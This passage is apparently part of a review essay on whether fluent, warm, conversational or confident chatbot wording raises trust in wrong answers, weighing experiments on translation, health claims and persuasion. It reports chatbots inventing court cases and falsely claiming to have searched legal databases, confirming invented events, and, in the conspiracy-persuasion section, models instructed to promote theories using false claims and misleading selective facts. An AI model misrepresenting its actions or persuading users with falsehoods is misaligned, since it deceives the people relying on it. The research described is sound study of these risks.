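The predictions overlap somewhat, since smooth wording may itself make a model seem human, and people may expect machines to write in a particular way. But only the fluency account gives a clear reason to expect smooth wording to matter when neither the tone nor the label changes.

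### When good prose was good evidence

None of this means that readers who use ease as a guide are being foolish. Reber and Unkelbach argue that the habit is justified as long as most of the statements people meet are true. They use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence:

p(true | fluent) = p(fluent | true) × p(true) / [p(fluent | true) × p(true) + p(fluent | false) × p(false)]

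p(true | fluent) is the probability that a statement is true given that it is easy to take in. Reber and Unkelbach assume that repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent. The fluency terms then cancel, so p(true | fluent) equals p(true), the share of statements that are true. In their example, 90% of fluent statements are true and people accept 60% of them, so they judge correctly 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time, which is better than chance.

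This defence is weaker than it looks, because someone who accepted six statements in ten at random would also be right 58% of the time. That accuracy comes entirely from the high share of true statements, and fluency helps only if true statements tend to be more fluent than false ones. Reber and Unkelbach give a reason to think they are. The Great Pyramid has one true height and endless possible false ones, so people should come across the true figure more often than any particular false one.

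Good writing used to be some evidence that a source was reliable. In *On trusting chatbots*, P. D. Magnus, a philosopher at the University at Albany, points out that someone who can write like a physicist has usually learned some physics. Magnus borrows a distinction from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans between being able to talk like an expert and being able to do the expert's work. Some people can talk like experts without much understanding, but in humans the two tend to go together. Good prose also took time and effort, which careless sources often didn't put in.

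Language models break the link between smooth prose and truth because they can imitate the style of experts on any subject, whether or not the content is right. To see how much this matters, suppose a reader thinks a source has a 50% chance of being reliable before seeing how well it writes.

| | Good prose is costly | Good prose is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable sources that write well | 80% | 98% |
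| Unreliable sources that write well | 20% | 95% |
| Ratio of the two | 4 | 1.03 |
| Chance that a well-written source is reliable | 80% | 51% |
| Chance that a clumsy source is reliable | 20% | 29% |

The ratio determines how much good prose should raise a reader's confidence in a source. When it is 4, even odds become four to one, or 80%. When it is 1.03, the odds barely change, so a reader who still uses the old ratio will be 80% confident in sources that are reliable only 51% of the time. Clumsy writing is still a warning sign, but it seldom helps because only 3.5% of sources in the second column are clumsy.

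The gap shrinks when most sources are good, but the mistake can still matter. If 94% of sources are reliable, a reader using the old ratio expects about 1.6% of the well-written ones to be bad, when in fact 5.8% are. The difference is only about four percentage points, but the reader will meet nearly four times as many bad sources as expected. Someone who uses a single chatbot that always writes well should learn nothing about reliability from its prose, because the ratio is exactly 1.

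A reader who infers knowledge from good writing should stop doing so on learning that the text came from a machine that writes everything well, but a reader who is simply responding to how easy the text is to read may go on believing it.

### Magnus's case against the usual checks

If style is no longer much use for judging a source, readers may also have trouble relying on their other methods. Magnus goes through the main ones and argues that chatbots frustrate all of them to some extent.

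Readers often rely on a source's authority. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't have any, because it models how people talk about the world and has no independent connection to it. His example is two lawyers who were fined in 2023 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked ChatGPT to confirm that the cases existed, it said it had looked them up in legal databases, which it could not consult.

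Readers can also ask whether the content is plausible, which still works for rejecting nonsense. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an obscure idea in the philosophy of science, it said that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Even a reader who knows no philosophy can see that two of those names don't match. But plausibility is a poor reason to accept a chatbot's claim, because a person who is guessing will often say so, whereas a chatbot may present a guess in the same tone as a fact.

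Readers can also test a source on what they already know. (Magnus calls this calibration, a different sense of the word from the match between confidence and accuracy.) It would be quite a coincidence if a human expert's knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's did. But ChatGPT could explain the well-known argument from inductive risk fairly well and then get the related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis completely wrong.

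Finally, readers can compare several sources. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, and that someone who will consult traditional sources has no obvious need for the chatbot. But a chatbot still seems useful to that person, because it can suggest an answer or a search term that takes a minute to confirm but would have taken an hour to find.

Magnus's argument about authority is also dated. He ran the philosophy example on ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, and many chatbots can now search the web and consult documents. A machine can also be worth believing without having any concern for truth. Magnus himself believes a shop's website when it lists an item as out of stock. That trust is reasonable because the website's link to the stockroom usually works, and whether a chatbot's answers are similarly dependable is an empirical question. Magnus accepts that his survey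 doesn't prove that chatbots can never be trusted.

### Whether users can learn a track record

The natural reply to Magnus is that users don't need to understand a chatbot or judge its style, because they can learn how often it is right by using it repeatedly, as people do with weather forecasts.

People can learn to associate fluency with falsehood. In *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007), Christian Unkelbach trained participants on statements whose truth was easy to judge, such as "Aluminum is heavier than gold". In one condition, all the false statements were in easy-to-read colours and all the true ones in hard-to-read colours. When participants later judged unfamiliar statements, they trusted the hard-to-read ones more. The association carried over to repetition, so that repeated statements seemed less true than new ones.

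Learned distrust of fluency may not carry over easily outside the laboratory. Vogel and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Silva and colleagues in which the test statements varied in contrast and repetition. Participants who had learned to distrust high contrast still trusted repeated statements. Similarly, a user who learns to discount a chatbot's confident tone might still trust its neat layout.

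Unkelbach's participants also had clear information about which statements were true. Chatbot users often lack this. Without it, students in the experiment by Jones and colleagues followed an assistant that was always wrong as readily as one that was always right, and many kept following the wrong one after seeing the correct answers.

The more reliable a model is, the more responses a user must check to find an error. Suppose 5.8% of a chatbot's responses contain a major error, the rate reported for GPT-5.2, and that errors occur independently. A user who carefully checks 20 responses has a 30% chance of finding no errors. It takes about 50 checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Learning separate error rates for medicine, tax and history would take about that many checks for each subject.

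Magnus adds that chatbots are "moving targets". Developers change them between uses, and when a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, the developer may have improved it generally or only patched that answer. Accuracy also depends on the topic, the wording of the question and the earlier conversation, so he thinks a single error rate would make no sense. This goes a little too far. An error rate for a named version on a defined set of questions is meaningful, and testers can check far more answers than any one user can, but the rate may not apply to a particular user's next question.

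The reply works best for narrow, repeated tasks where mistakes show up quickly. A programmer who asks for the same kind of short script every day and runs each one will soon have a useful record. Someone who asks once whether two medicines are safe together has no such record and may never find out whether the answer was right.

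## Whether polished wording hides factual errors

To test whether polished wording hides factual errors, researchers need readers who know the subject well enough to notice them, such as fans of a well-known story. An experimenter could quiz people on *The Lord of the Rings*, admit only those who answered at least seven of ten questions correctly, and have them read clumsy and polished chats about the story, some of which contain hallucinations.

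Such a quiz wouldn't show whether a participant could catch a particular error. Someone who scores seven out of ten still doesn't know about three in ten facts of that difficulty, and would miss a false statement about one of them however badly the chatbot wrote. It would be safer to ask participants afterwards about the exact facts the chatbot got wrong, and to count only the errors missed by people who knew the answer. Fans may also enjoy catching mistakes about Middle-earth, whereas someone asking about a tax deadline probably just wants the date.

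*Eclipsing Expertise* (Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury, 2026) describes a test in which professionals receive advice from an AI system. The wording varies in eloquence, but the analysis stays the same and always contains one logical error that the researchers chose in advance. Essaied and colleagues suspect that eloquence makes experts put in less effort and leave the thinking to the system too early, especially when the AI writes the way they expect an expert to write. The paper's abstract lists expected contributions, not results, so it is not yet evidence that eloquence makes experts less careful.

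Every version of the advice in this design contains the error, so a drop in detection could mean either that experts are worse at telling flawed advice from sound advice (lower sensitivity) or that they need stronger evidence before reporting an error (a higher criterion). Giving some experts a version without the error would distinguish the two.

### Smooth translations that misstate their source

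Machine translation is a useful test because a translation can read well and still be wrong. Researchers therefore judge fluency separately from adequacy, which is how faithfully a translation preserves the meaning of its source.

*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) gives the example of a Spanish sentence about several small screens, "Habían varias pantallas chicas", which was translated as "There were several girls in glasses." The word "chicas" can mean either "small" or "girls", and nothing in the English shows that the wrong meaning was chosen. Another sentence, about writing one's thoughts on a sticky note, became "I wrote my thoughts on the sticky book", which an English reader would at least suspect was wrong. The study classes this as a fluency error, but it also changes the meaning, so fluency and accuracy are not always easy to separate.

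Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, compared how good translations, accurate but clumsy ones, and smooth but inaccurate ones affect users' trust in a translation system. Users reacted strongly to the clumsy translations and were much less concerned about the inaccurate ones. This was a pilot study, and they wanted larger, better-designed studies to confirm the result. They considered misleading translations rare, but argued that developers should flag them because users implicitly trust a translation that reads well.

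Martindale and Carpuat's result does not establish whether smooth wording concealed the errors, because the comparison leaves out translations that are both clumsy and wrong. Suppose users' average trust is 8 out of 10 after good translations, 4 after clumsy but accurate ones and 7 after smooth but wrong ones. If trust after clumsy and wrong translations would have been 3, errors lower trust by one point in either style, and smooth wording raises it by four whether or not the translation is accurate. If it would have been 1, errors lower trust by three points in clumsy translations but only one in smooth translations, so smooth wording does reduce the loss of trust from errors.

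Another, simpler reason users react more to bad grammar is that they can see it in the translation itself. To notice a wrong meaning, they have to compare the translation with the source, and most people use a translator because they can't read the source.

In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) told 306 English-speaking participants that they were testing a translation tool called TransLingo, which appeared to translate an English passage into Chinese and back. Because the original and final texts were both in English, participants could compare them side by side.

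In fact, the researchers had prepared all the texts in advance. For the readable version, ChatGPT-4 paraphrased the original to make it as easy to read as possible. For the faithful version, a researcher edited that paraphrase to restore material it had simplified or left out. Some participants saw two simple stories with sentences averaging 15 words. Others saw two passages from a nineteenth-century translation of Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, with sentences averaging 72 words. Everyone rated the quality of each translation, compared with the original, from 1 (extremely poor) to 7 (excellent).

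| | Stories, readable | Stories, faithful | *Meditations*, readable | *Meditations*, faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in reading ease over the original | 14.1 | 4.8 | 70.4 | 56.4 |
| Overlap with the original's content words | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Average quality rating (1–7) | 5.27 | 5.85 | 5.21 | 5.23 |
| Average trust in the system (0–10) | 6.70 | 7.43 | 6.73 | 6.57 |

The first row uses the Flesch score, a standard measure based on word and sentence length. Higher scores mean easier text. Overlap is the number of content words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either.

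Participants rated the faithful translations of the stories 0.58 points higher than the readable ones, a difference of a little over half a standard deviation. Those who saw the faithful versions also trusted the system more and gave it more credit for understanding, anticipating and planning. Smooth wording did not stop people from favouring the more faithful text when they could easily compare it with the original. However, the stories were already easy to read, so making them easier may have had little appeal.

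People rated the two versions of the *Meditations* almost identically, although the faithful one overlapped with the original about three times as much as the other. A smaller difference in content can't easily explain this, because the gap in overlap was nearly the same for the stories (0.34) as for the *Meditations* (0.31). Mao and colleagues call this an evaluability gap, meaning that people could see the source but their ratings did not reflect how much of it the translation had kept.

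Readers may not have noticed what was missing, since few people will check a 72-word sentence of Stoic philosophy clause by clause. Or they may have noticed but thought the easier prose made up for it. The readable version's advantage in reading ease was larger for the *Meditations* (14 points) than for the stories (nine), so readers had more reason to accept the omissions. A single rating of overall quality can't distinguish these explanations. Separate ratings of readability and faithfulness would help, and asking people to mark missing or altered content would help more.

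The tie is also less certain than the averages suggest. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.38 points in favour of the readable version to 0.41 in favour of the faithful one, so a moderate preference either way remains possible. The researchers also tested the two versions in separate periods, between August 2023 and February 2025, and did not randomly assign people to them. If the people who rated the faithful versions were 0.3 points more generous about everything, correcting for that would leave the faithful version 0.28 points ahead for the stories but put the readable version 0.28 points ahead for the *Meditations*.

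The researchers did randomly assign people to the stories or the *Meditations* within each period, so a difference in generosity wouldn't explain why the gap between versions depended on the text. That dependence is the more secure finding, although it was small and the statistical evidence for it was not very strong (*p* = 0.034). It also rests on only two texts of each kind, and the two kinds differed in genre, topic and age as well as difficulty.

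The readable versions mainly simplified or left out content, and a reader who misses an omission doesn't necessarily come to believe anything false. The overlap score is also lower for paraphrases that keep the meaning, so part of the apparent loss may be harmless.

Chatbot users are usually worse off than these participants because they have no original to compare with the answer. Mao and colleagues cite work by Chiesurin and colleagues on conversational question answering, in which fluent answers that fitted in with what the user had said seemed more trustworthy even when they did not match the underlying evidence. Because those answers were also well adapted to the user, the extra trust may not have come from their fluency.

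### Clearer prose without extra credibility

Some of the best evidence against a strong effect of polished wording comes from a comparison of ChatGPT with Wikipedia. In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023), 606 people read four short texts about the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate. Two were the openings of Wikipedia articles, and ChatGPT wrote the other two when asked for a dictionary article of about the same length. The researchers checked ChatGPT's texts and found no major mistakes.

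Participants rated how well 11 descriptions fitted each text, from 1 (very poorly) to 5 (very well). The researchers combined the ratings into four scores: competence ("accurate", "complete" and "knowledgeable"), trustworthiness, clarity and engagement.

| | ChatGPT, median | Wikipedia, median | Effect size, *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.50 | 4.33 | 0.26 |
| Engagement | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.13 |
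| Competence | 4.33 | 4.33 | No significant difference |
| Trustworthiness | 4.33 | 4.17 | No significant difference |

The ChatGPT texts also seem to have been easier to read. People spent about 5% less time per word on them and did just as well on the comprehension questions. According to the processing fluency account, that ease should have made the texts seem more accurate, but the competence scores did not differ.

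In the same data, clarity and competence scores correlated at 0.64, so texts rated as clear also tended to be rated as competent. This correlation doesn't show that clear writing makes a source seem knowledgeable, because generous raters give high marks for everything, which produces a correlation even if clarity has no influence. If clarity had strongly influenced competence ratings, ChatGPT's advantage in clarity should have given it some advantage in competence. The experiment was large enough to detect the small difference in engagement, so it would probably have detected that advantage too.

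These results don't rule out a smaller effect. The ratings were close to the top of the scale, which left little room for polish to raise them. The openings of popular Wikipedia articles are well written, so the experiment compared good prose with slightly clearer prose. Polish may matter more when the alternative is clumsy, as it did for Martindale and Carpuat's users. The texts were also accurate, so the experiment could test whether polish makes accurate text more credible, but not whether it hides errors.

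Huschens and colleagues also varied the page layout. Some people saw all four texts in ChatGPT's interface, some in Wikipedia's and some as plain text. None of the four scores differed noticeably between these groups, although the machine heuristic might suggest that a familiar chatbot's interface would affect credibility.

Flores Cruz found something similar with passages that did contain problems. In the first of her two experiments, readers looked for inconsistencies in AI-written passages that named a human author, an AI author or no author. Some inconsistencies were between two parts of a passage, and others were between the passage and what readers already knew. The named author did not significantly affect how many inconsistencies readers caught, how well they told inconsistent text from consistent text, or how willing they were to object. In exploratory analyses, reading comprehension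 and working memory predicted how well readers detected errors.

The second experiment varied presentation speed, not wording. Slower presentation made readers more willing to object but no better at telling errors from correct text. Speed had no effect on attitudes to AI, although earlier research had suggested that people prefer faster systems. The experiment still bears on the idea that difficult text makes people more careful. The fastest speed, 600 words per minute, is more than twice a normal reading pace and must have made the passages harder to take in, yet readers objected less, perhaps because they didn't have time to work out what was wrong. Difficulty may therefore make readers more suspicious only when they have time to stop and reread, as they normally can with a chatbot's answer.

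### Errors that academics let pass

The evaluation by Oliveira and colleagues has more realistic examples, because its three evaluators judged real chatbot answers to everyday and deliberately misleading questions. All three were academics on the research team who knew the study's purpose.

The study's final round included questions about things that did not exist. Mistral's chatbot, LeChat, described the changes that a "UNESCO Charter on AI Education" had supposedly introduced in May 2025. Gemini confirmed that an invented summit on AI and democracy had taken place in Brussels and listed its outcomes. It cited credible sources, but they covered only the general topics that such a summit might have discussed.

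When asked about a UNESCO charter that doesn't exist, Gemini said so, but then listed changes that UNESCO had made in the field. None of the evaluators objected. Oliveira and colleagues consider the list misleading speculation and take the evaluators' silence as a sign that they trust a convincing machine. This is their most prominent example of a missed error, but whether it was an error is debatable. The user might well want to know what UNESCO has done instead, so an evaluator could reasonably accept the list once Gemini had corrected the mistake.

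One question was a request for help planning a spring trip to Japan to see the cherry blossom, with travel possible only in mid-May. LeChat suggested three cherry blossom festivals held at other times, and mentioned only at the end that the trees have usually finished flowering by mid-May. Evaluators rarely reported irrelevant or misplaced material of this kind, and often seemed to regard extra detail as a benefit. One marked down a clear and complete answer for being too short.

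The evaluators also disagreed. When DeepSeek planned a train journey to a meeting, one evaluator gave its answer the lowest score for relevance because it contained no actual timetable. Another noticed the same omission and gave a middling score, while the third gave full marks without comment. All three read the same prose, so its fluency can't explain why their scores differed.

Oliveira and colleagues' study can't establish their conclusion that evaluators become less able to recognise errors as answers become more fluent and plausible, because it didn't compare fluent answers with clumsy versions of the same answers. The questions and scoring forms also changed between rounds. Evaluators may have missed errors because they were tired, because the forms confused them, or because checking whether a summit took place meant leaving the page to search. The study does show that academic training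 and awareness of the problem are not enough to catch every error.

Length is a particular problem when people or programs compare whole answers. For *Style Over Substance* (2023), researchers had GPT-4 write answers with deliberate flaws. Some contained one or more factual errors, and others imitated the grammatical mistakes of people learning English. GPT-4 then ranked the answers using two different prompts. With one of the prompts, it ranked an answer with a minor factual error above a correct but short one.

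GPT-4 ranked the short answer below both a less accurate answer and a less polished one, written in an advanced learner's English. The short answer's brevity seems to have counted against it more than a small factual error or some imperfect grammar counted against the others, so the ranking may not reflect a preference for polish over truth. GPT-4 is not a human reader, but Oliveira's evaluators also favoured longer answers, and in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Some of what looks like an effect of fluency in ordinary use may therefore be an effect of length.

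### Reduced detection or a bonus for good style

The translation and credibility experiments provide some evidence that readers rate well-written text more favourably overall, but do not establish that polish makes them worse at detecting errors. The preference for good style also had limits. Users strongly disliked clumsy translations, but when people could easily compare a translation with its source, they preferred the more faithful version to the more readable one. Readers found ChatGPT's prose clearer than Wikipedia's, but did not consider it more accurate.

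The *Meditations* result is the best candidate for a case where polished wording hid errors, but people may have noticed the omissions and forgiven them. A clearer test would need to confirm that participants know the relevant facts, show them clumsy and polished versions of both right and wrong answers, and record which statements each person objects to.

It matters in practice whether polish makes readers more likely to believe all answers or only wrong ones. Suppose it raises belief in every answer by ten percentage points. If 58 out of 1,000 answers contain a major error, the rate reported for GPT-5.2, readers will accept about six more bad answers and about 94 more good ones. If 570 out of 1,000 are wrong, as in the test of chatbots on financial questions, they will accept 57 more bad answers and only 43 more good ones. Raising belief in all answers can therefore help people who use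 a reliable model, unless the few extra errors they accept are serious enough to outweigh the benefit. If polish raised belief only in wrong answers, it would do harm however reliable the model was.

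## Whether a conversational, warm or confident manner raises trust in wrong answers

Researchers have tested how a chatbot's manner affects trust by changing the manner while keeping the facts the same. They have shown people wrong answers on a plain page or as a chat reply, with or without a cheerful greeting, and with "definitely" or "perhaps" before the mistake. In several cases they also tested right answers.

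### Conversational style

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person picked a question from a list and got a false answer, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The answers varied in how conversational they were. People found the more conversational answers more credible, even when the claims were absurd. The conversational style also weakened the negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines lack human intuition.

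McVerry reports the direction of these results but not their size. Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether the effect is specific to wrong answers.

Liao and Sundar also tested ways to restore some doubt. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Two other groups had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer. One of these groups could ignore the button, and nearly half of its members clicked it. The other had to click it before continuing. A fourth group had no way to check. The icon didn't reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims.

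Comparing people who clicked with people who didn't may exaggerate the benefit, because those who already doubted the answer were probably more inclined to check it. It is fairer to compare the group that had to click with the group that had no button, since neither group could choose whether to click.

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) tested accurate and inaccurate answers in two experiments with 1,222 people. Participants read the answers on a page resembling an online encyclopedia, watched a video of a chatbot typing the same words, or heard a voice assistant speak them. The inaccurate answers contained factual errors and contradictions. For example, one told people who meet a wolf to make loud noises so that it won't notice them, advice that a reader can reject without knowing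 anything about wolves.

In both experiments, people were worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones when they heard them than when they read them on a static page. When a chatbot typed out the answers, people did significantly worse than with the static page in the second experiment (*p* = 0.029) but not in the first (*p* = 0.212). Labelling the page, chatbot and voice as Wikipedia, ChatGPT and Alexa made no difference.

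Processing fluency can't explain these results. In the first experiment, people found the typed-out answers and the static page equally easy to understand (5.95 and 5.97 out of 7). They found the voice harder to follow (5.61), yet rated its answers the most credible. People did report more social presence, the feeling of interacting with an intelligent being, with the typed-out answers (3.72) than with the page (2.49). That fits social-response theory, but Anderl and colleagues didn't vary social presence separately, so they can't show that it caused the difference in credibility.

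The pace of the text might also have mattered, since someone reading a page can stop or go back, whereas a video of typing moves on by itself. Flores Cruz found that faster presentation made readers less willing to report inconsistencies.

The encyclopedia page and the chatbot were also different kinds of source, but this probably made the chatbot's advantage in credibility smaller. When Anderl and colleagues asked about sources in general, people rated online encyclopedias as more trustworthy than chatbots or voice assistants, but they still found the specific answers less credible on the encyclopedia page.

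In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026), a conversational format did harm only when the information was false. The researchers showed 405 people in Poland two true and two false health claims as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. Participants rated the credibility of each from 1 to 5.

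| Format | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 |

Presenting the claims in a conversation made the false ones seem more credible but had no significant effect on how credible the true ones seemed. Ratings of the true claims were near the middle of the scale, so they had plenty of room to rise. The experiments on polished wording did not establish a similar difference between true and false claims.

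But the forum posts raised the credibility of false claims even more than the ChatGPT conversations did, so the effect isn't specific to AI. The formats also differed in other ways, as the article had a photograph and the forum post came from a username that suggested health expertise. The study used only two false claims, one promoting urine therapy and one denying that most people with high blood pressure need medication. A peculiarity of either could have influenced the result.

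The German experiment in which people considered a scientist more objective than a chatbot may seem to contradict these findings. In it, 1,059 adults read the same advice about nanoparticles in sunscreen, attributed to either a professor or a chatbot. They rated the professor's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7 and the chatbot's at 5.11. They rated the information's credibility at 5.38 when it was attributed to the professor and 4.96 when it was attributed to the chatbot. The researchers had expected the chatbot to do better.

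That comparison is between two sources, but the experiment also varied the style, showing some people all the text at once and others a chat that unfolded gradually, with typing indicators. The unfolding chat made both the professor and the chatbot seem more objective and trustworthy, although being a machine counted against the chatbot. The advice was accurate, so the experiment is evidence that style affects trust in general, but not that it affects whether people detect errors.

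### Warmth and human-likeness

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested whether a friendly tone makes people accept wrong answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly. For example, when asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, the chatbot either correctly named a tigress from Champawat or wrongly named a mosquito.

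Some people saw neutral answers, while others saw the same answers rewritten in a warm style, with emojis, "Amazing question!" at the start and an offer to explore the topic further at the end. Everyone could search the web.

When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often. Yazan and colleagues estimate that the odds of agreeing were about twice as high as with the neutral version. Someone with a 50% chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of agreeing with the warm one, though this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval roughly 52% to 80%).

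The estimated effect was almost the same for right answers (1.9 times the odds, *p* = 0.057) as for wrong ones (*p* = 0.030). Yazan and colleagues emphasise that it was significant only for wrong answers, but it only just missed significance for right ones. These results give no reason to think that warmth works differently on wrong answers. More likely, it makes people slightly more likely to agree with whatever the chatbot says.

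Warmth also had no clear effect on how many questions people got right, even when the chatbot was wrong. This is possible because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

The experiment may have understated the effect of warmth. People rated even the neutral chatbot as fairly warm, at 4.78 out of 7 compared with 5.66 for the warm one. The analysis also controlled for people's trust in chatbots, which they reported after the task. If the warm chatbot made people more trusting, and they agreed with it more for that reason, the estimated effect of warmth would leave out some of that increase in agreement.

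Human-likeness may change how people react to an error even if it doesn't stop them noticing it. In *Can you imagine?*, Bernhard, Brendel and Lichtenberg (2025) found that hallucinations by customer-service chatbots reduced satisfaction with the service, but less so when people perceived the chatbot as human-like. The researchers therefore recommend that companies make their chatbots human-like. But satisfied customers may have spotted the false answer and forgiven the chatbot rather than believed it. That would be good for the company but might make customers less wary the next time.

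Hesitations make a spoken system less fluent, but they might also make it seem more human, because people often hesitate when they speak. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025) had people play a picture-matching game with a recorded voice that they believed was a live speech agent. The voice began its descriptions with "uh" or "um" in one version and spoke fluently in the other. The researchers analysed data from 56 people, who rated the agent before and after the game.

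Ratings of the fluent agent's competence and dependability fell during the game, while those of the hesitant agent barely changed. The hesitation appears to have kept the agent's perceived competence from falling without making it seem more human, as the two agents did not differ significantly in how human they seemed. Jacka and colleagues suggest that the hesitation suited a game in which each player could see things the other couldn't. The sample was small and the experiment didn't test wrong answers, but it is a counterexample to the idea that smoother delivery always makes a machine seem more capable.

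### Confident wording

Hesitation also makes a speaker sound less sure. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied how confident a written argument sounded while keeping the argument itself the same. They showed each of 800 people an image, a short description of a situation, and a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether someone's behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail.

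They then made the wording hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral ("likely", "suggests") or confident ("definitely", "without doubt"). Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Wording | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
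| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording made people less likely to report an error but did not significantly affect their agreement or trust, so measuring only trust would have missed the effect.

Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny, but it may have made people more reluctant to object whether or not there was an error. The three percentages in the table average 46%, whereas people reported errors in about 58% of the flawed explanations, so the percentages seem to include sound explanations, where any reported error was a false alarm. If the confident tone reduced false alarms as well as correct reports, people may have been just as good at telling sound reasoning from flawed reasoning. But the drop in reported errors was largest for explanations with a missing step, so a confident tone may do more to hide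 errors that are already hard to see.

Missing steps were much harder to notice than the other errors. People reported an error in 39.4% of explanations with a missing step, 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail. They also reported one in 15.5% of the sound explanations. This gives a signal detection sensitivity (d') of about 0.75 for missing steps and 1.5 for contradictions. A reader can spot a contradiction from the text alone but has to know what the explanation should contain to notice a missing step.

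The verdict had a larger effect than the tone. When sound reasoning about a moral scenario ended in the verdict that matched the label in the researchers' dataset, 4% of people reported an error in the reasoning, compared with 27% when it ended in the opposite verdict. People seem to have judged the reasoning partly by whether they agreed with the verdict.

This might also explain why expressed confidence had so little effect on trust here but strongly affected people's judgements in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. Their participants often knew little about the factual questions they were answering, so "I am sure" was one of the few clues they had. Most people have their own opinion on whether someone has behaved badly, and can compare the model's verdict with it.

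### Fluent arguments for conspiracy theories

In a conversation, a chatbot can adapt its arguments to the user's replies. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps true claims more than false ones. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that the researchers had instructed to argue either for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

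An AI fact-checker with web access classified 91% of the theories as false. The percentages in the table below come from its checks of the models' claims.

| Model | Change in belief after arguing for the theory | False claims when arguing for it | Change in belief after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 |
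| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | 5.9% | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% | −18.5 |

Without an instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o was about as effective at raising belief in the theories as at lowering it. Among the newer models, Gemini was more persuasive against the theories, while Claude and Grok were slightly more persuasive in favour of them, so truth had no consistent advantage. Making more false claims didn't clearly make a model more persuasive, since Claude raised belief at least as much as Gemini with less than half the share of false claims.

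GPT-5.2 was an exception. When the researchers prompted it to promote a theory, it usually generated counterarguments instead, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Only 3.6% of the model's claims were false.

For GPT-4o, the instruction to be accurate worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't. It often began by presenting accurate facts and ended by arguing against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations. In the rest, it did argue for the theory, but its effect on belief was only 64% as large as that of the standard model. The instruction did not significantly weaken its arguments against the theories.

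The accurate version could still mislead people through selective use of facts. For example, a chatbot could truthfully state that governments have run secret experiments on their citizens, and leave the user to conclude that aircraft are spraying chemicals to control people's behaviour. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. A user who checked each sentence would find nothing wrong, so paltering resembles the missing steps that people struggled to notice in Park and colleagues' experiment.

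Truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. False beliefs were also easy to correct. After people learned that the model had misled them and discussed its false claims with a second chatbot, they believed the theory less than at the start.

Arguments against a theory also changed what people said they would post online much more than arguments for one did. The share who said they would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after a model argued against it, but rose by no more than 8.8 points after a model argued for it. People may be more careful about a claim when their reputation is at stake.

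All of these conversations were fluent, so the experiments don't measure how much fluency contributed. They show that people often can't tell a good argument from a bad one during a conversation. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against them (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5). They also found the model more collaborative when it promoted a theory. Participants had chosen theories they half believed, so a model that argued for one was partly agreeing with them. A chatbot can therefore seem friendly because of what it says, even without emojis or compliments.

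### Style compared with users' attitudes

People differed greatly in how easily the models persuaded them. Costello and colleagues estimated the gap in belief change between people who heard arguments for a theory and people who heard arguments against it. The gap was 39.1 points for the most easily persuaded quarter of participants and 17.5 for the least easily persuaded quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Age, religiosity and political views had no reliable effect.

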